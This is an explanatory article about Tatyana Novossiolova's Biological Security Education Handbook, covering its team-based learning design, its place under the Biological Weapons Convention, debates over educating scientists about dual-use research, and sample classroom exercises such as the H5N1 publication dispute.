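# Tatyana Novossiolova's Biological Security Education Handbook and team-based learning for life scientists

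## What the handbook is and where it came from

The *Biological Security Education Handbook*, by Tatyana Novossiolova, is a free 85-page manual for teaching life scientists how others could misuse their work and what scientists can do to prevent it. The Bradford Disarmament Research Centre, an arms control group at the University of Bradford in England, published it in January 2016. The manual depends on a companion textbook, *Preventing Biological Threats* (2015), by Simon Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues, which its editors call the Guide. Learners read one chapter of the Guide before class, then do the Handbook's quizzes and group exercises in class.

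The exercises follow team-based learning (TBL), in which students read in advance, take a short test alone and then again as a team, and spend more than half the session solving problems in their teams. Each topic comes with learning objectives, test questions and two team exercises, ready to photocopy. Novossiolova allows about two hours for a topic and asks for no preparation beyond the Guide chapter, though she recommends a second facilitator for groups of more than 30.

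The University of Bradford wrote both books mainly for life science undergraduates and their lecturers. In its launch notice, *Preventing Biological Threats: The role of scientists*, the university said it also hoped that scientists at any stage of their careers would find the material useful. The people who tried the exercises before publication included students, epidemiologists, biosafety officers and government officials.

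### Biosecurity, biosafety and dual use

"Biosecurity" means different things to different professions, and Whitby and colleagues list its definitions in a table. For the World Health Organization, laboratory biosecurity means measures that stop people from losing, stealing, diverting or deliberately releasing pathogens and toxins. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization applies the word to food safety, animal and plant health, and invasive species. On a poultry farm during a bird flu outbreak, it means cleaning, disinfecting and keeping infected birds out.

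Novossiolova and the Guide both use a broader definition, in which biosecurity means successfully minimising the risk that the biological sciences "will be deliberately or accidentally misused" in a way that harms humans, animals, plants or the environment. The definition includes awareness and understanding of the risks among the means of minimising them, so a seminar is a biosecurity measure under this definition, as is a lock on a freezer.

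Biosafety is the protection of people and the environment from accidental exposure to biological agents, using measures such as gloves, safety cabinets and filtered air. The Handbook's definition of biosecurity includes accidental misuse, so it is broader than the usual shorthand that biosafety protects people from germs and biosecurity protects germs from people. The Guide treats good laboratory biosafety and biosecurity as the foundation and places its own subject "beyond the laboratory door".

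The meaning of "dual use" has shifted. The older sense, common in export control, covers technology with both civilian and military applications, such as a fermenter that can grow a strain for a vaccine or for a weapon. The newer sense covers well-meant research that someone else could use to hurt people once it is published. Rappert and Davidson (2008), in *Improving oversight*, treated "dual-use" as an umbrella phrase with more than one sense, and people still use it that way.

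*Toward a collaborative, collective and integrative international CBRN security education*, by Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues, traces the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 US National Research Council report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One of the cases that started the discussion was from 2001, when an Australian laboratory put an immune-system gene into mousepox virus to try to make a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice. The altered virus turned out to be more virulent than the natural one, even in immune mice.

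The two senses cover different cases. A vaccine that protects soldiers as well as civilians is dual use in the older sense, even though nobody has misused it. A terrorist's use of a published paper involves no military, so it fits the newer sense but not the older one. The Guide's chapter on TBL includes a quiz question on the best definition of the dual-use dilemma. The first option is "both civilian and military application", but the option that matches the Guide's own usage is research that people can use for human betterment and can also misuse for malevolent ends.

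The newer sense has its own difficulty because almost any advance in biology might help somebody do harm, as a second National Research Council committee argued in 2006. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, therefore uses a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". This is work that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply, with serious consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The standard example is the 2011 work that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. It was a gain-of-function experiment, meaning one that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most such experiments are routine, as Koos van der Bruggen explains in the Guide. The worrying ones make a dangerous pathogen more virulent, help it spread or widen the range of hosts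 it can infect.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The handbook's background is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 26 March 1975. Many writers, including Novossiolova, call it the BTWC, with a T for toxins. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological and toxin weapons, but lets them work with pathogens for protective, medical and other peaceful purposes. Paul van den IJssel, the Dutch diplomat who presided over the treaty's 2011 Review Conference, counted 173 member states in his preface to the Guide. The BWC has no verification system and no inspectorate to check that members comply, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate in The Hague.

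### Novossiolova and the work at Bradford

Novossiolova's background is in international relations rather than laboratory science. According to her biography at the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA), she took both her degrees at Bradford, a BA in International Relations and Security Studies and a PhD in International Politics and Security. She was a Wellcome Trust Scholar in the university's Division of Peace Studies while the two books were in preparation. She edited the Guide with Whitby, Gerald Walther and Malcolm Dando, wrote its chapter on TBL, and wrote the opening and closing chapters with Whitby.

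She later moved to the Center for the Study of Democracy, a research institute in Bulgaria, at first as a Research Fellow in its Law Program, and kept publishing with her Bradford colleagues. In one article, Novossiolova, Whitby and Dando argued that the "web of prevention" is still vital. The term means the combination of treaties, national laws, laboratory rules, disease control and education that keeps biology from being misused. In 2021 she advised the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe on a training programme for laboratory staff in Ukraine. She also co-wrote a five-part comics series on dual use with a research centre at London Metropolitan University. She is now a Senior Analyst at the Center. *Future-Proofing Biosecurity* (2026), an issue of the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report, lists her under that title as moderator of a panel on chemical and biological weapons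 at an EU disarmament conference in Brussels on 9–10 November 2026.

By the time Novossiolova wrote the Handbook, people at Bradford had spent about ten years trying to reach working scientists. The effort began in 2005, when the social scientist Brian Rappert and colleagues started a series of seminars. Magne and colleagues count 90 seminars in 13 countries. Dando, who trained as a biologist before turning to arms control, was an early partner in Rappert's work.

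Unlike a seminar series, online material does not need a visiting expert each time. *Building a BTWC Education Module for Life Scientists* (Dando, 2008) describes a workshop where about 16 people discussed how to build an online module. They were South Africans from universities and industry, and foreign developers of teaching material. The plan was an introductory case study followed by five main elements, including hostile misuse, the web of prevention, and regulation. Bradford also worked with the Landau Network-Centro Volta, an Italian organisation, on a survey of what European universities taught on the subject, reported in *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm*.

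Bradford, the Landau Network and Japan's National Defence Medical College jointly produced the module, which appeared in 2009, first in English and Japanese. The University of Bradford's *Educational Module Resources (EMR)* page lists 21 lectures with lecturer's notes and links to references and videos. The lecture titles in the *Education Module Resource* range from biological warfare in antiquity to the growth of "dual use bioethics". Bradford was firm that this was a "module resource" rather than a ready-made course, and that lecturers should build their own lectures, seminars or role-plays from it. This made the material flexible but left lecturers to design the class themselves.

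In 2010 Bradford and its partners moved on to training lecturers, with a 12-week online "train-the-trainer" course in which participants had to show how they would use the module to teach others. The University of Bradford's *Improving the effectiveness of the biological weapons non-proliferation regime* reports that 75 life scientists from 14 countries took the course, with bursaries from the US State Department. That document is the university's own case for the impact of its research, so it dwells on successes, but its chronology is better than that of Magne and colleagues, who date the module to 2006 and the courses to 2011. The 2006 date is unlikely to be right if Dando was still describing the module as a plan in January 2008.

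Two colleagues at Bradford, Simon Tweddell and Rebecca McCarter of the School of Pharmacy, introduced Novossiolova to team-based learning (TBL), and she thanks them in the Handbook for tips on its use. In November 2012 Bradford held its first biosecurity seminar in this format, with the Landau Network and colleagues from the universities of Turin and Coimbra. Thirty people took part, most of them students of the life sciences, law, engineering and international relations, and their feedback was favourable. Over the next three years Novossiolova and her partners used the format, in whole or in part, in Georgia, Jordan, Ukraine, Moldova, Morocco, Tajikistan and the United States.

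### The making of the two books

The project that produced the Guide and the Handbook began in August 2014, when Bradford won a grant for a teaching resource that anyone in the world could use. Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development and the British Ministry of Defence paid for it under the Global Partnership, an international programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In the preface, Van den IJssel also thanks Jordan for "funding and involvement", but the credits in both books name only the Canadian and British ministries and include a disclaimer that the contents do not represent their views.

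The Guide took about a year to produce. Its authors met three times, in Bradford and Copenhagen, to review outlines, drafts and then final chapters. At the start, a small group of science education specialists, including Tweddell, asked whom the book was for and how it would reach them. Whitby and colleagues credit the group with asking "all the critical questions". Many of the chapter authors were practitioners. An FBI specialist wrote about the bureau's dealings with scientists, the head of INTERPOL's bioterrorism unit about policing, and officials of the Public Health Agency of Canada about their own regulations. The grant also covered a translation into Arabic.

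Bradford launched the two books together in Geneva on 15 December 2015, at a side event chaired by the British ambassador during the annual BWC meeting. The timing suited the books' message because member states had already endorsed education for scientists and were due to hold their next Review Conference in late 2016. The Guide is dated December 2015 and the Handbook January 2016.

### How the Handbook fits the Guide

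The Guide has 21 chapters in six parts. The Handbook has 19: an introduction, 17 chapters of exercises and a conclusion. The exercise chapters, numbered 2 to 18, match the Guide chapters with the same numbers, so a class that has read chapter 6 of the Guide does the exercises in chapter 6 of the Handbook.

| Chapters in both books | Part of the Guide | Subjects of the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | Threats and responses | Gain-of-function research, past weapons programmes, bioterrorism, natural outbreaks, the BWC, the web of prevention |
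| 8–11 | Scientists, organisations and biosecurity | Dual use and responsible conduct, industry and the overlap of chemistry with biology, scientific organisations, reviews of science under the BWC |
| 12–13 | Biosecurity and law enforcement | Partnership between scientists and police, communication between agencies |
| 14–18 | States and biosecurity | Denmark, Jordan, South Africa, Canada, international regulation |

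The last three chapters of the Guide have no exercises. Two are about teaching methods and are written for the lecturer, and the third is the conclusion.

Novossiolova used backward design to write the exercise chapters. She chose a key concept and the learning objectives first, then wrote questions to serve them, whereas a traditional course starts from a textbook and sets its objectives last. Most chapters contain a few objectives, five multiple-choice questions worth 20 points in total, a problem with eight possible answers for teams to debate, and a practical scenario. A few chapters differ. For the test in chapter 18, learners write down the names of international agreements and the bodies responsible for them. In chapter 17, teams play the managers of a Canadian laboratory and draft one of its internal policies.

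The University of Bradford's project page, *Preventing Biological Threats*, offers two appendices as separate files. Appendix A has detailed notes on preparing, running and assessing a session. Appendix B suggests how to combine selected chapters into a single seminar or a short course, depending on the time available and the audience. Novossiolova invites lecturers to adapt the material to their own needs, but the copy in Bradford's repository links to a Creative Commons licence that lets people share the text free of charge for non-commercial purposes and does not let them distribute altered versions.

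## The case for teaching scientists under the Biological Weapons Convention

Novossiolova wrote the Handbook for lecturers and made the case for it to diplomats. In August 2015, four months before the launch of the two books, she told a side event at a BWC meeting in Geneva that without a large and long-term effort "ignorance would remain the norm" (Novossiolova, 2015, *Enhancing Biosecurity Education*).

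Her argument, pieced together from those slides and the two books, is that states that join the BWC must enforce its ban at home, and that enforcement depends on researchers because they are often the only ones who understand an experiment well enough to see how somebody could misuse it. In her view, few researchers know the treaty or have thought about the risk, so governments should make sure that someone teaches them.

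The argument depends heavily on the step about researchers. Princess Sumaya bint El Hassan, president of Jordan's Royal Scientific Society, defends it in her foreword to the Guide by Whitby and colleagues, arguing that codes of conduct and oversight systems are unlikely to succeed unless scientists understand the risks better. For example, a rule requiring researchers to report worrying results is not much use if they cannot recognise them.

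In *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm*, Giulio Mancini and James Revill argued for starting with students. Making a sophisticated biological weapon probably requires at least undergraduate training in the life sciences, and undergraduates are the largest group with specialist training. They are also still forming their professional habits.

### What the treaty requires

Article IV of the BWC obliges each member to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons on its territory. A state can prohibit these activities through criminal law, but prevention allows a wider range of measures. Because the treaty has no provision on teaching, advocates of education base their case on the duty to prevent.

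However, members have returned to the subject at their meetings. Mancini and Revill collected statements from the earlier Review Conferences, and Novossiolova quoted statements from 2008, 2011 and 2013 in her slides. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021) added the list from the 2016 conference.

| Meeting | What members agreed on education |
|---|---|
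| Second, Third and Fourth Review Conferences (1986, 1991, 1996) | In slightly varying words, to urge that medical, scientific and military teaching include information on the BWC and the 1925 Geneva Protocol |
| Sixth Review Conference (2006) | To promote training for people who have access to dangerous agents or could modify them |
| Meeting of States Parties (2008) | That teaching should cover the risks of misuse, scientists' moral obligations, and activities that could conflict with the treaty or the law |
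| Seventh Review Conference (2011) | To note "the value" of national measures that make people in biology aware of states' obligations |
| Meeting of States Parties (2013) | On the value of accessible courses, active learning, links with bioethics teaching, and assessing the impact |
| Eighth Review Conference (2016) | To note the value of national measures again, including awareness, training programmes and voluntary codes of conduct |

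Article IV is binding law, but a government that ignores the sentence on awareness in a Review Conference's final document breaks no obligation. Members adopt that document by consensus. It is good evidence of how they read the treaty, and one government can quote it to another. "Notes the value" is also mild wording, since members did not "undertake" to teach anybody or even "call upon" each other to do so.

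In the Guide's conclusion, Novossiolova and Whitby called the 2016 Review Conference "a golden opportunity". They hoped members would agree on the need to act on awareness, which could then give education a place in the next programme of annual meetings. But the conference's passage on national measures used the same wording as in 2011.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone a little further. Novossiolova, Mancini and Dando (2013) compare the two treaties in *Effective and Sustainable Biosecurity Education*. In April 2013 the chemical treaty's members "called upon" governments and the treaty's secretariat to encourage professional bodies to teach scientists about misuse early in their training. This is still not a legal duty, but it specifies who should do the work. In 2015 the members also approved an advisory board on education and outreach.

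UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, exists alongside the BWC and binds all states. It aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The duties that Novossiolova and colleagues take from it cover national controls on making, using, storing and moving biological materials, but not what universities teach.

Education can therefore be called a recognised way of implementing Article IV, because members listed it among their "national implementation measures". But the documents do not make it a condition of compliance, so a state with good laws and no biosecurity teaching has kept to the text. According to a United Nations (2012) working paper, a group of governments including Japan, Kenya, Ukraine and the United States used wording in 2011 that is about as strong as the documents justify, recommending awareness-raising as a preventive measure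 "in the spirit of Article IV".

### The evidence that few scientists knew

The claim that scientists are unaware rests first on the British seminars that Rappert and Dando reported in May 2005. Dando later repeated their four findings in slides on the website of the WFCC, the World Federation for Culture Collections. He and Rappert had found little evidence that participants:

- regarded bioterrorism or bioweapons as a substantial threat;
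- thought that life science research contributed to the threat;
- knew of the current debates about dual-use research;
- were familiar with the BWC.

These findings are judgements about what came up in discussion, with no count of who knew what. Only the last two are clearly about ignorance, such as not having heard of the BWC. A biologist who doubts that bioterrorism is a substantial threat may have thought about it and disagreed with the organisers.

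In their 2008 European survey, Mancini and Revill looked at 142 degree courses at 57 universities in 29 countries, aiming for two undergraduate and two master's courses at each university. They searched for modules on biosecurity, bioethics and biosafety, and for any reference to the BWC, dual use or codes of conduct, and they wrote to teaching staff. Only 3 of the 57 universities offered a specific biosecurity module, and all three were optional.

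The counts for individual courses are less stark. Nearly half of the courses had a bioethics module and 27 had one on biosafety. Mancini and Revill found a clear reference to biosecurity in 37 courses (about one in four), to codes of conduct in 31, to dual use in 29, and to the BWC, biological weapons or arms control in 22 (about one in six or seven).

They drew the sample mainly from highly ranked universities, with at most four from each country, and described it as inclusive rather than representative. Information on some courses was unclear or unavailable, and a lecturer may well discuss mousepox without listing it in the syllabus. Even so, they would have to have missed a great deal of teaching for the true figure to be much higher than 3 out of 57. When the two researchers presented the results to lecturers and security experts in Como in October 2008, many participants wanted compulsory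 teaching. They also pointed to full timetables and a shortage of suitable material, and Bradford set out to provide that material.

Both studies are now old, and the newer evidence supports the same conclusion but isn't much stronger. In 2025 the International Biological Security Education Network (IBSEN), run by researchers at London Metropolitan University, drew attention to a survey of 127 researchers at a prestigious university in the United States, a country that has debated dual use for two decades. All 127 worked directly with DNA or RNA in organisms, cells or viruses. The survey concluded that they had significant room to improve, particularly on biosecurity and the risks of dual-use information.

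Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, surveyed undergraduate life science courses at some of the top American universities and found a "substantial void" in biosecurity education, according to *Promoting Biosecurity Awareness and Responsibility*. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, judged that awareness was still low and efforts to raise it were fragmented. Olsen and Lee (2025) wrote the lesson plans in *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource* for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium because researchers' training still did not integrate biosecurity well.

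Several of these people work in biosecurity education and have an interest in finding that awareness is low. But critics of the field also accept that finding, and cite research from countries as different as Argentina, Kenya, Israel and Ukraine. Awareness may have risen a good deal since 2005 while remaining low, but these studies can't establish a trend because none of the newer ones repeats the 2008 survey with the same method.

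### A model from nuclear security

Members of the BWC have agreed on the value of education for decades, but few universities provide it. Novossiolova accepted that one more textbook would not be enough to change this. In 2012 she and Graham Pearson, a Bradford colleague, proposed nuclear security education as a model, and she took the idea to the side events in Geneva.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up an International Nuclear Security Education Network in 2010. By 2015 it had more than 130 member institutions, which developed training material together, trained lecturers and approached other universities. Novossiolova drew on this experience to list what biology needed. Governments should lead and fund the work. National authorities, industry, professional bodies and universities should follow a common plan, with milestones and indicators to measure whether the teaching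 works.

Her first milestones were an international strategy, a network of educators, curricula and textbooks, regional training centres, and regular government reports to the BWC. Models for compulsory modules would come later. In *The future role of civil scientists*, Dando wrote more bluntly that "state-level actions are needed for a real change".

Novossiolova offered the Guide as an example of the state-led approach, but it only partly fits that description, since two governments paid for it but no government required anyone to use it. On the same slides, she quoted a July 2015 statement by three British research funders, including the Wellcome Trust, who preferred a system "based primarily upon self-governance by the scientific community". The Guide's conclusion calls for a mixture of scientist-led and government-supported work.

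The comparison with nuclear security is imperfect because the IAEA has a budget, a staff and a nuclear security plan that includes education, while the BWC has only a small support unit in Geneva. Nuclear materials are also kept at a limited number of licensed sites, whereas people do biology in hospitals, farms, companies and universities almost everywhere. The nuclear case shows that a network can grow quickly when an international agency supports it, but biology has no equivalent agency.

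A biological counterpart, IBSEN, was in its first year in 2024, some twelve years after the Bradford proposal. In *Lessons for Biosecurity Education from the International Nuclear Security Education Network*, Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues studied the nuclear network to find practices IBSEN could copy. But IBSEN is run by a university research centre, so it still lacks the official backing that was central to the model.

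### Whether ignorance is the problem

The case so far assumes that scientists who know more will act differently. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, three social scientists at King's College London, questioned this after years of attending meetings on biosecurity and synthetic biology, the field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), they argued that programmes to educate scientists put too much responsibility on the scientific community and too little on institutions and politics. They also thought these programmes cast scientists as "naive dupes" who unknowingly hand dangerous knowledge to villains.

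Part of their argument is that the danger lies more with trained scientists than with outsiders, because laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Policy discussions tend to focus instead on an outsider who reads a published paper and builds a weapon from it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001, by contrast, to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the Department of Defense and already knew that such research could be misused.

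Marris and colleagues add that well-funded military research gets far less scrutiny than amateurs do. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent $35 million on a single synthetic biology programme in 2012–2014 and planned to spend another $115 million by 2018. Students taught to worry about terrorists reading journals may never consider who funds the research.

A course that begins by telling experienced researchers how little they know could also quickly alienate them. Marris and colleagues cite interviews in which Caitriona McLeish and Paul Nightingale found British scientists much more willing to help with biosecurity if people treated them as "guardians".

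The Guide includes a case that the ignorance theory does not easily explain. Koos van der Bruggen writes that the two scientists who led the 2011 bird flu experiments were indisputably aware of the risks. One of them, Ron Fouchier, had sat on the biosecurity advisory board of the Dutch academy of sciences. He knew the arguments and did the work anyway. Awareness of the risks made it possible for his colleagues to debate whether he should have, but those who were as well informed as he was still disagreed.

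Novossiolova replies with the idea of a web of prevention, in which no single measure has to stop misuse alone. The idea grew out of Pearson's work in the early 1990s. In the 2021 version, Novossiolova and colleagues divide the web into two halves. The biosecurity half consists of the ban on weapons, export controls, counter-terrorism, and the security of laboratories and dual-use research. The biosafety half covers health and food safety, the protection of biodiversity, and the safe handling and transport of biological agents. Education is part of the work on laboratories and dual-use research, so it is one of many measures in the web.

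In the Handbook, Novossiolova likewise calls biosecurity awareness "a responsibility incumbent upon all" and names policy makers, legislators, industry and the security community along with scientists. The Guide has chapters on police, companies and governments. Catherine Jefferson, one of the three critics, wrote the Guide's chapter on bioterrorism. The critics concede that education is worthwhile within a larger strategy, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

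This answers the complaint about overburdened scientists fairly well, at least as far as the two books go. It does less to address the assumption about ignorance. The fact that education is one of several preventive measures does not show that it works, and combining them makes its effect harder to test, since nobody can say which measure prevented an attack that never came. The better defence of education is that other measures depend on it. A review committee can examine a risky experiment at the planning stage only if someone in the laboratory notices that it may need review. That justifies modest teaching for everyone who works at the bench, even if ignorance is not the main danger.

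### Policy since 2022

International bodies have since moved towards the same position. WHO (2022) published a global framework for managing biological risks and dual-use research. It defines awareness-raising as informing scientists and the wider world that biosecurity has an "essential place" in responsible life science. It also gives examples of education and training, alongside other tools for governments, funders and institutions. The framework is guidance, so governments can choose whether to follow it.

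*Biorisk Governance*, a report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) (Opatowski, 2025), sets out seven approaches to biosecurity education, drawn from past and present initiatives, and a step-by-step roadmap for building the subject into life science teaching. Opatowski treats education as one of several measures that can improve biosecurity in combination, which is the idea behind the web of prevention. She also finds that training still often overlooks the risks and that lack of awareness is widespread.

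The BWC's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group in 2022 to look for ways to strengthen the treaty. At the group's sixth session, in Geneva in August 2025, Shang (2025, *Biosecurity education*) presented a side event on moving biosecurity education from concept to implementation. Anyone with a sponsor can hold a side event, and it produces no text that governments have to agree on. Novossiolova had made her case at side events in 2013 and 2015.

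The treaty's support unit now runs a Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship, and UNIDIR and two partners teach a course on the BWC for diplomats. Shang and other academics at London Metropolitan University want governments to link IBSEN formally to the BWC before the next Review Conference, which would bring its standing closer to that of the nuclear network it was modelled on. In its August 2025 newsletter, IBSEN still described long-term funding and planning as problems.

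## How a session works and which cases it uses

Novossiolova wrote the Handbook so that a lecturer new to biological security could follow a script to teach scientists about misuse.

### Before the class

Learners receive the Guide chapter at least a week before the session. The lecturer prepares a pack for each team with copies of the tests and exercises, cards lettered A to H, and a flipchart and pens.

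The lecturer also forms the teams. In the facilitation notes, Novossiolova suggests asking everyone to stand in a line, ordered by length of experience or by how strongly they agree with some statement. They then count off by the number of teams. With 35 learners and seven teams, they count from one to seven repeatedly, and everyone with the same number forms a team of five. Neighbours in the line have similar experience or opinions, so counting off gives each team a mix. Novossiolova also wants to avoid cliques within teams, and counting off separates friends who lined up together.

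### The two hours

| Step | Minutes | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual test | 10 | Answer questions on the reading alone, with books closed |
| Team test | 10 | Answer the same questions together, still with books closed |
| Appeals and feedback | 20 | Challenge questions or answers, and hear the hard points explained |
| First exercise | 15 | Agree on one of eight options and defend it |
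| Second exercise | 45 | Work through a scenario and present the result |
| Debrief | 10 | Say what was useful and what was not |

The individual test shows who has understood the reading. In the team test, members have to explain their answers to each other, and anyone who skipped the reading has little to contribute. Novossiolova relies more on the embarrassment of being unprepared than on the lecturer's authority to get students to read. She recommends scratch cards that show immediately whether the team's answer is correct and record how many attempts it needed.

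During appeals, a team can object to the wording of a question or to the official answer if it gives reasons. The lecturer should take the objection seriously, then briefly explain whatever people found difficult.

In the first exercise, every team works on the same problem and holds up the letter of its answer at the same time, so that a hesitant team can't copy another. A spokesperson then explains the team's reasons, which matter more than the letter. In the second exercise, teams produce something such as a plan or a policy, and they may mark each other's work.

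The steps add up to 110 minutes, which leaves little spare time, especially since the facilitation notes also call for a debrief after each exercise. Seven teams presenting for three minutes each would use 21 of the 45 minutes set aside for the second exercise, so the timetable suits three or four teams better.

Novossiolova matches the steps to Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of kinds of learning that runs from remembering to creating. She counts the team test as "applying", which is rather high because students are answering the same questions a second time.

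### The bird flu chapter

Chapter 2 covers the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, which Koos van der Bruggen recounts in the Guide by Whitby and colleagues. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in the United States, had similar results. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the editors consulted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that had funded both studies. NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

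In December the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. According to van der Bruggen, this was the first time anyone had advised against publishing a scientific article in full because of the risk of misuse. Influenza researchers called for a temporary moratorium in January 2012. In February a WHO meeting of mostly influenza experts recommended full publication once the authors had dealt with the security concerns. In March, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by a split vote on Fouchier's.

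The Dutch government then required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript, although the rules exempt basic research. His employer applied under protest, and both papers had been published by June. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, partly because it thought the work had a practical purpose and so was not basic research.

In October 2014 the White House suspended new grants for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Federal laboratories had recently had accidents with other pathogens, and the argument was now more about accidents and scientific value than about deliberate misuse. Van der Bruggen suspects that the researchers welcomed this shift because they were the experts on the subjects now being debated.

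One of the five quiz questions is why influenza researchers called for the moratorium. The choices are the board's advice to cut details from the papers, Fouchier's first announcement, a new US oversight policy, and the Dutch decision on export control. Novossiolova prints no answer key, but the answer is probably the board's advice, judging by the Guide's timeline. The board gave it a month before the moratorium. Fouchier's announcement came four months before the moratorium, and the other two events came after it.

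In an invented example, a team of five answers five questions worth 4 points each. Alone, the members score 8, 12, 12, 12 and 16, an average of 12. On four of the questions, most members are right, so a majority vote would give the team 16. Only one member, who scored 12, knows the answer to the fifth, the reason for the moratorium. If she persuades the others, the team scores 20 and beats its best member. The gain shows that at least one member knew each answer, but not that the other four will remember what she told them, because nobody tests them alone again.

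The first exercise is to decide who bears most responsibility for the prolonged debate. The options are:

- A. The media, who spread panic after the announcement.
- B. The funding agencies, who should have demanded a detailed analysis of security risks and benefits.
- C. The local biosafety committees, who should have insisted on security risk assessments before, during and after the experiments.
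- D. The scientists, who should have had safeguards in place before they applied for funding.
- E. The advisory board, which should have allowed publication in December 2011.
- F. The security community, who should have written guidelines on which research to restrict.
- G. The journals, which should have published without consulting anyone in government.
- H. The US government, which should have classified the papers.

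A team that picks E or G probably thinks there was too much interference, and one that picks H thinks there was too little. B, C and D all place the failure earlier, before there was a manuscript. These options make for a good argument, but the question assumes that a long debate was bad and that somebody must be to blame. Van der Bruggen's chapter reports strong calls for more open discussion, yet no option lets a team say that the debate was worth having.

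The version Novossiolova used at Bradford in 2012 was more open in one respect, since she asked whether there was a better way to handle the controversy. But its scenario described the scientists as "utterly unaware" of the security concerns. She had made this up to provoke discussion, according to a note in the Guide, and she left it out of the Handbook.

In the second exercise, teams receive a six-stage timeline of a research project, adapted from a 2007 proposal by the advisory board. For each stage, they identify the scientists' responsibilities and suggest at least one action. The right-hand column below is an invented example of what a team might write.

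| Stage | A possible action |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept and design | Ask whether a less risky study could answer the same question |
| 2. Funding application and award | Describe the risk of misuse in the proposal |
| 3. Institutional approval | Ask the committee to consider misuse as well as accidents |
| 4. Ongoing research | Agree whom to tell if a result is more worrying than expected |
| 5. Development of the manuscript | Seek security advice before sending it to a journal |
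| 6. Publication | Explain the purpose of the work and the safety measures |

This is the stronger of the two exercises because working through the stages in order shows a team how many earlier chances there were to raise the problem. In 2011 the advisory board became involved only after the authors had submitted their papers, when the work was finished and the board could advise only on what to publish.

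### Four other exercises

In chapter 3, the teams play scientists who have published research on a fungus that attacks coca, the source of cocaine. They discover that their own country's army has used the data to mass-produce the fungus and attack plantations in a neighbouring country without its consent. Reports of harm to soil and human health follow. The teams must decide how to verify the story, whom to contact and how to win over sceptical colleagues. Because the scientists' own government misuses the research, the exercise partly answers the complaint that biosecurity training focuses on terrorists and neglects the military.

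In Chapter 4, each team acts as the biosafety committee of a laboratory that holds the agents of anthrax, plague and Q fever. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the committee has to propose at least three security measures, and the guiding questions draw attention to the "insider threat", meaning staff who misuse their access. The measures must not obstruct research, and teams also have to work out how to make colleagues comply.

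In chapter 8, teams write a code of conduct for their institution and a plan for introducing it. The hardest part is probably persuading colleagues that the code is more than another bureaucratic burden.

In the chapter 18 scenario, university lecturers want to add biosecurity to their courses but find little support in national education policy. They plan a nationwide campaign to change that policy, choosing which treaty documents to cite and which ministries, funders and professional bodies to approach. Learners practise making Novossiolova's case to a government but get no prompt to question it.

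### Designing from the goals backwards

Chapter 2 clearly shows Novossiolova's backward design, in which she sets the goals before the questions. The chapter's goals are to understand the new security concerns and scientists' wider responsibilities, and to appreciate what scientists can do about the risks. The quiz mainly serves the first goal, the argument over blame the second, and the timeline the third.

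However, the Handbook only partly follows backward design, because each set of exercises starts from an existing chapter of the Guide. Novossiolova could choose goals only within what that chapter covered.

Lecturers get more freedom in the course-planning appendix, where Novossiolova starts from the audience and suggests which chapters to combine:

| Audience | Core chapters | Optional chapters |
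|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 2 or 8; 6; 7 or 18 | One of 3–5; one of 9–11 |
| Master's students | 2 or 8; one of 3–5; 6; 7 or 18 | One of 9–11; 12 or 13 |
| PhD students | 2 or 8; 7 or 18; 12 or 13; one of 14–17 | One of 3–5; 6; one of 9–11 |
| Working professionals | One of 3–5; 7 or 18; 12 or 13; one of 14–17 | 2 or 8; 6; one of 9–11 |

Undergraduates begin with dual use, the BWC and the wider rules. PhD students have more laboratory experience, so their course focuses on prevention and response, including the police and one country's national system. Chapter 6, on the BWC, is therefore optional for PhD students and professionals, which is odd in a project that relies so heavily on that treaty to make its case.

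Few departments have room for a full semester on biosecurity, and Novossiolova advises starting small, for example within an existing bioethics course. She also offers the chapter selections for PhD students and professionals as one-day courses. Four two-hour chapters would take eight hours plus breaks, so her alternative of two half-days for PhD students looks more realistic.

### Changes for a single seminar

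Team-based learning works best when teams stay together for a semester and members rate each other's contributions, because someone who hasn't done the reading lets down people they will meet again the next week. At a one-off seminar, teams form on the day, so this pressure is missing.

To help participants arrive prepared, Novossiolova suggests sending the reading out early, reminding people of it, and perhaps adding a short video. If more than half still arrive unprepared, the lecturer can open with an overview of the chapter or a short film. This allows a useful discussion, but it takes time from a full timetable. It also changes what the individual test measures, since people may answer from what they have just heard rather than from the reading.

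### Who decides the right answer

Novossiolova designed the questions in the first exercise so that no option stands out as the single correct one, but she invites instructors to use the Guide to choose which answer they will "consider 'correct'". An instructor could use that choice just to start a discussion. However, learners who know that the instructor has an answer in mind may look for it instead of arguing for their own.

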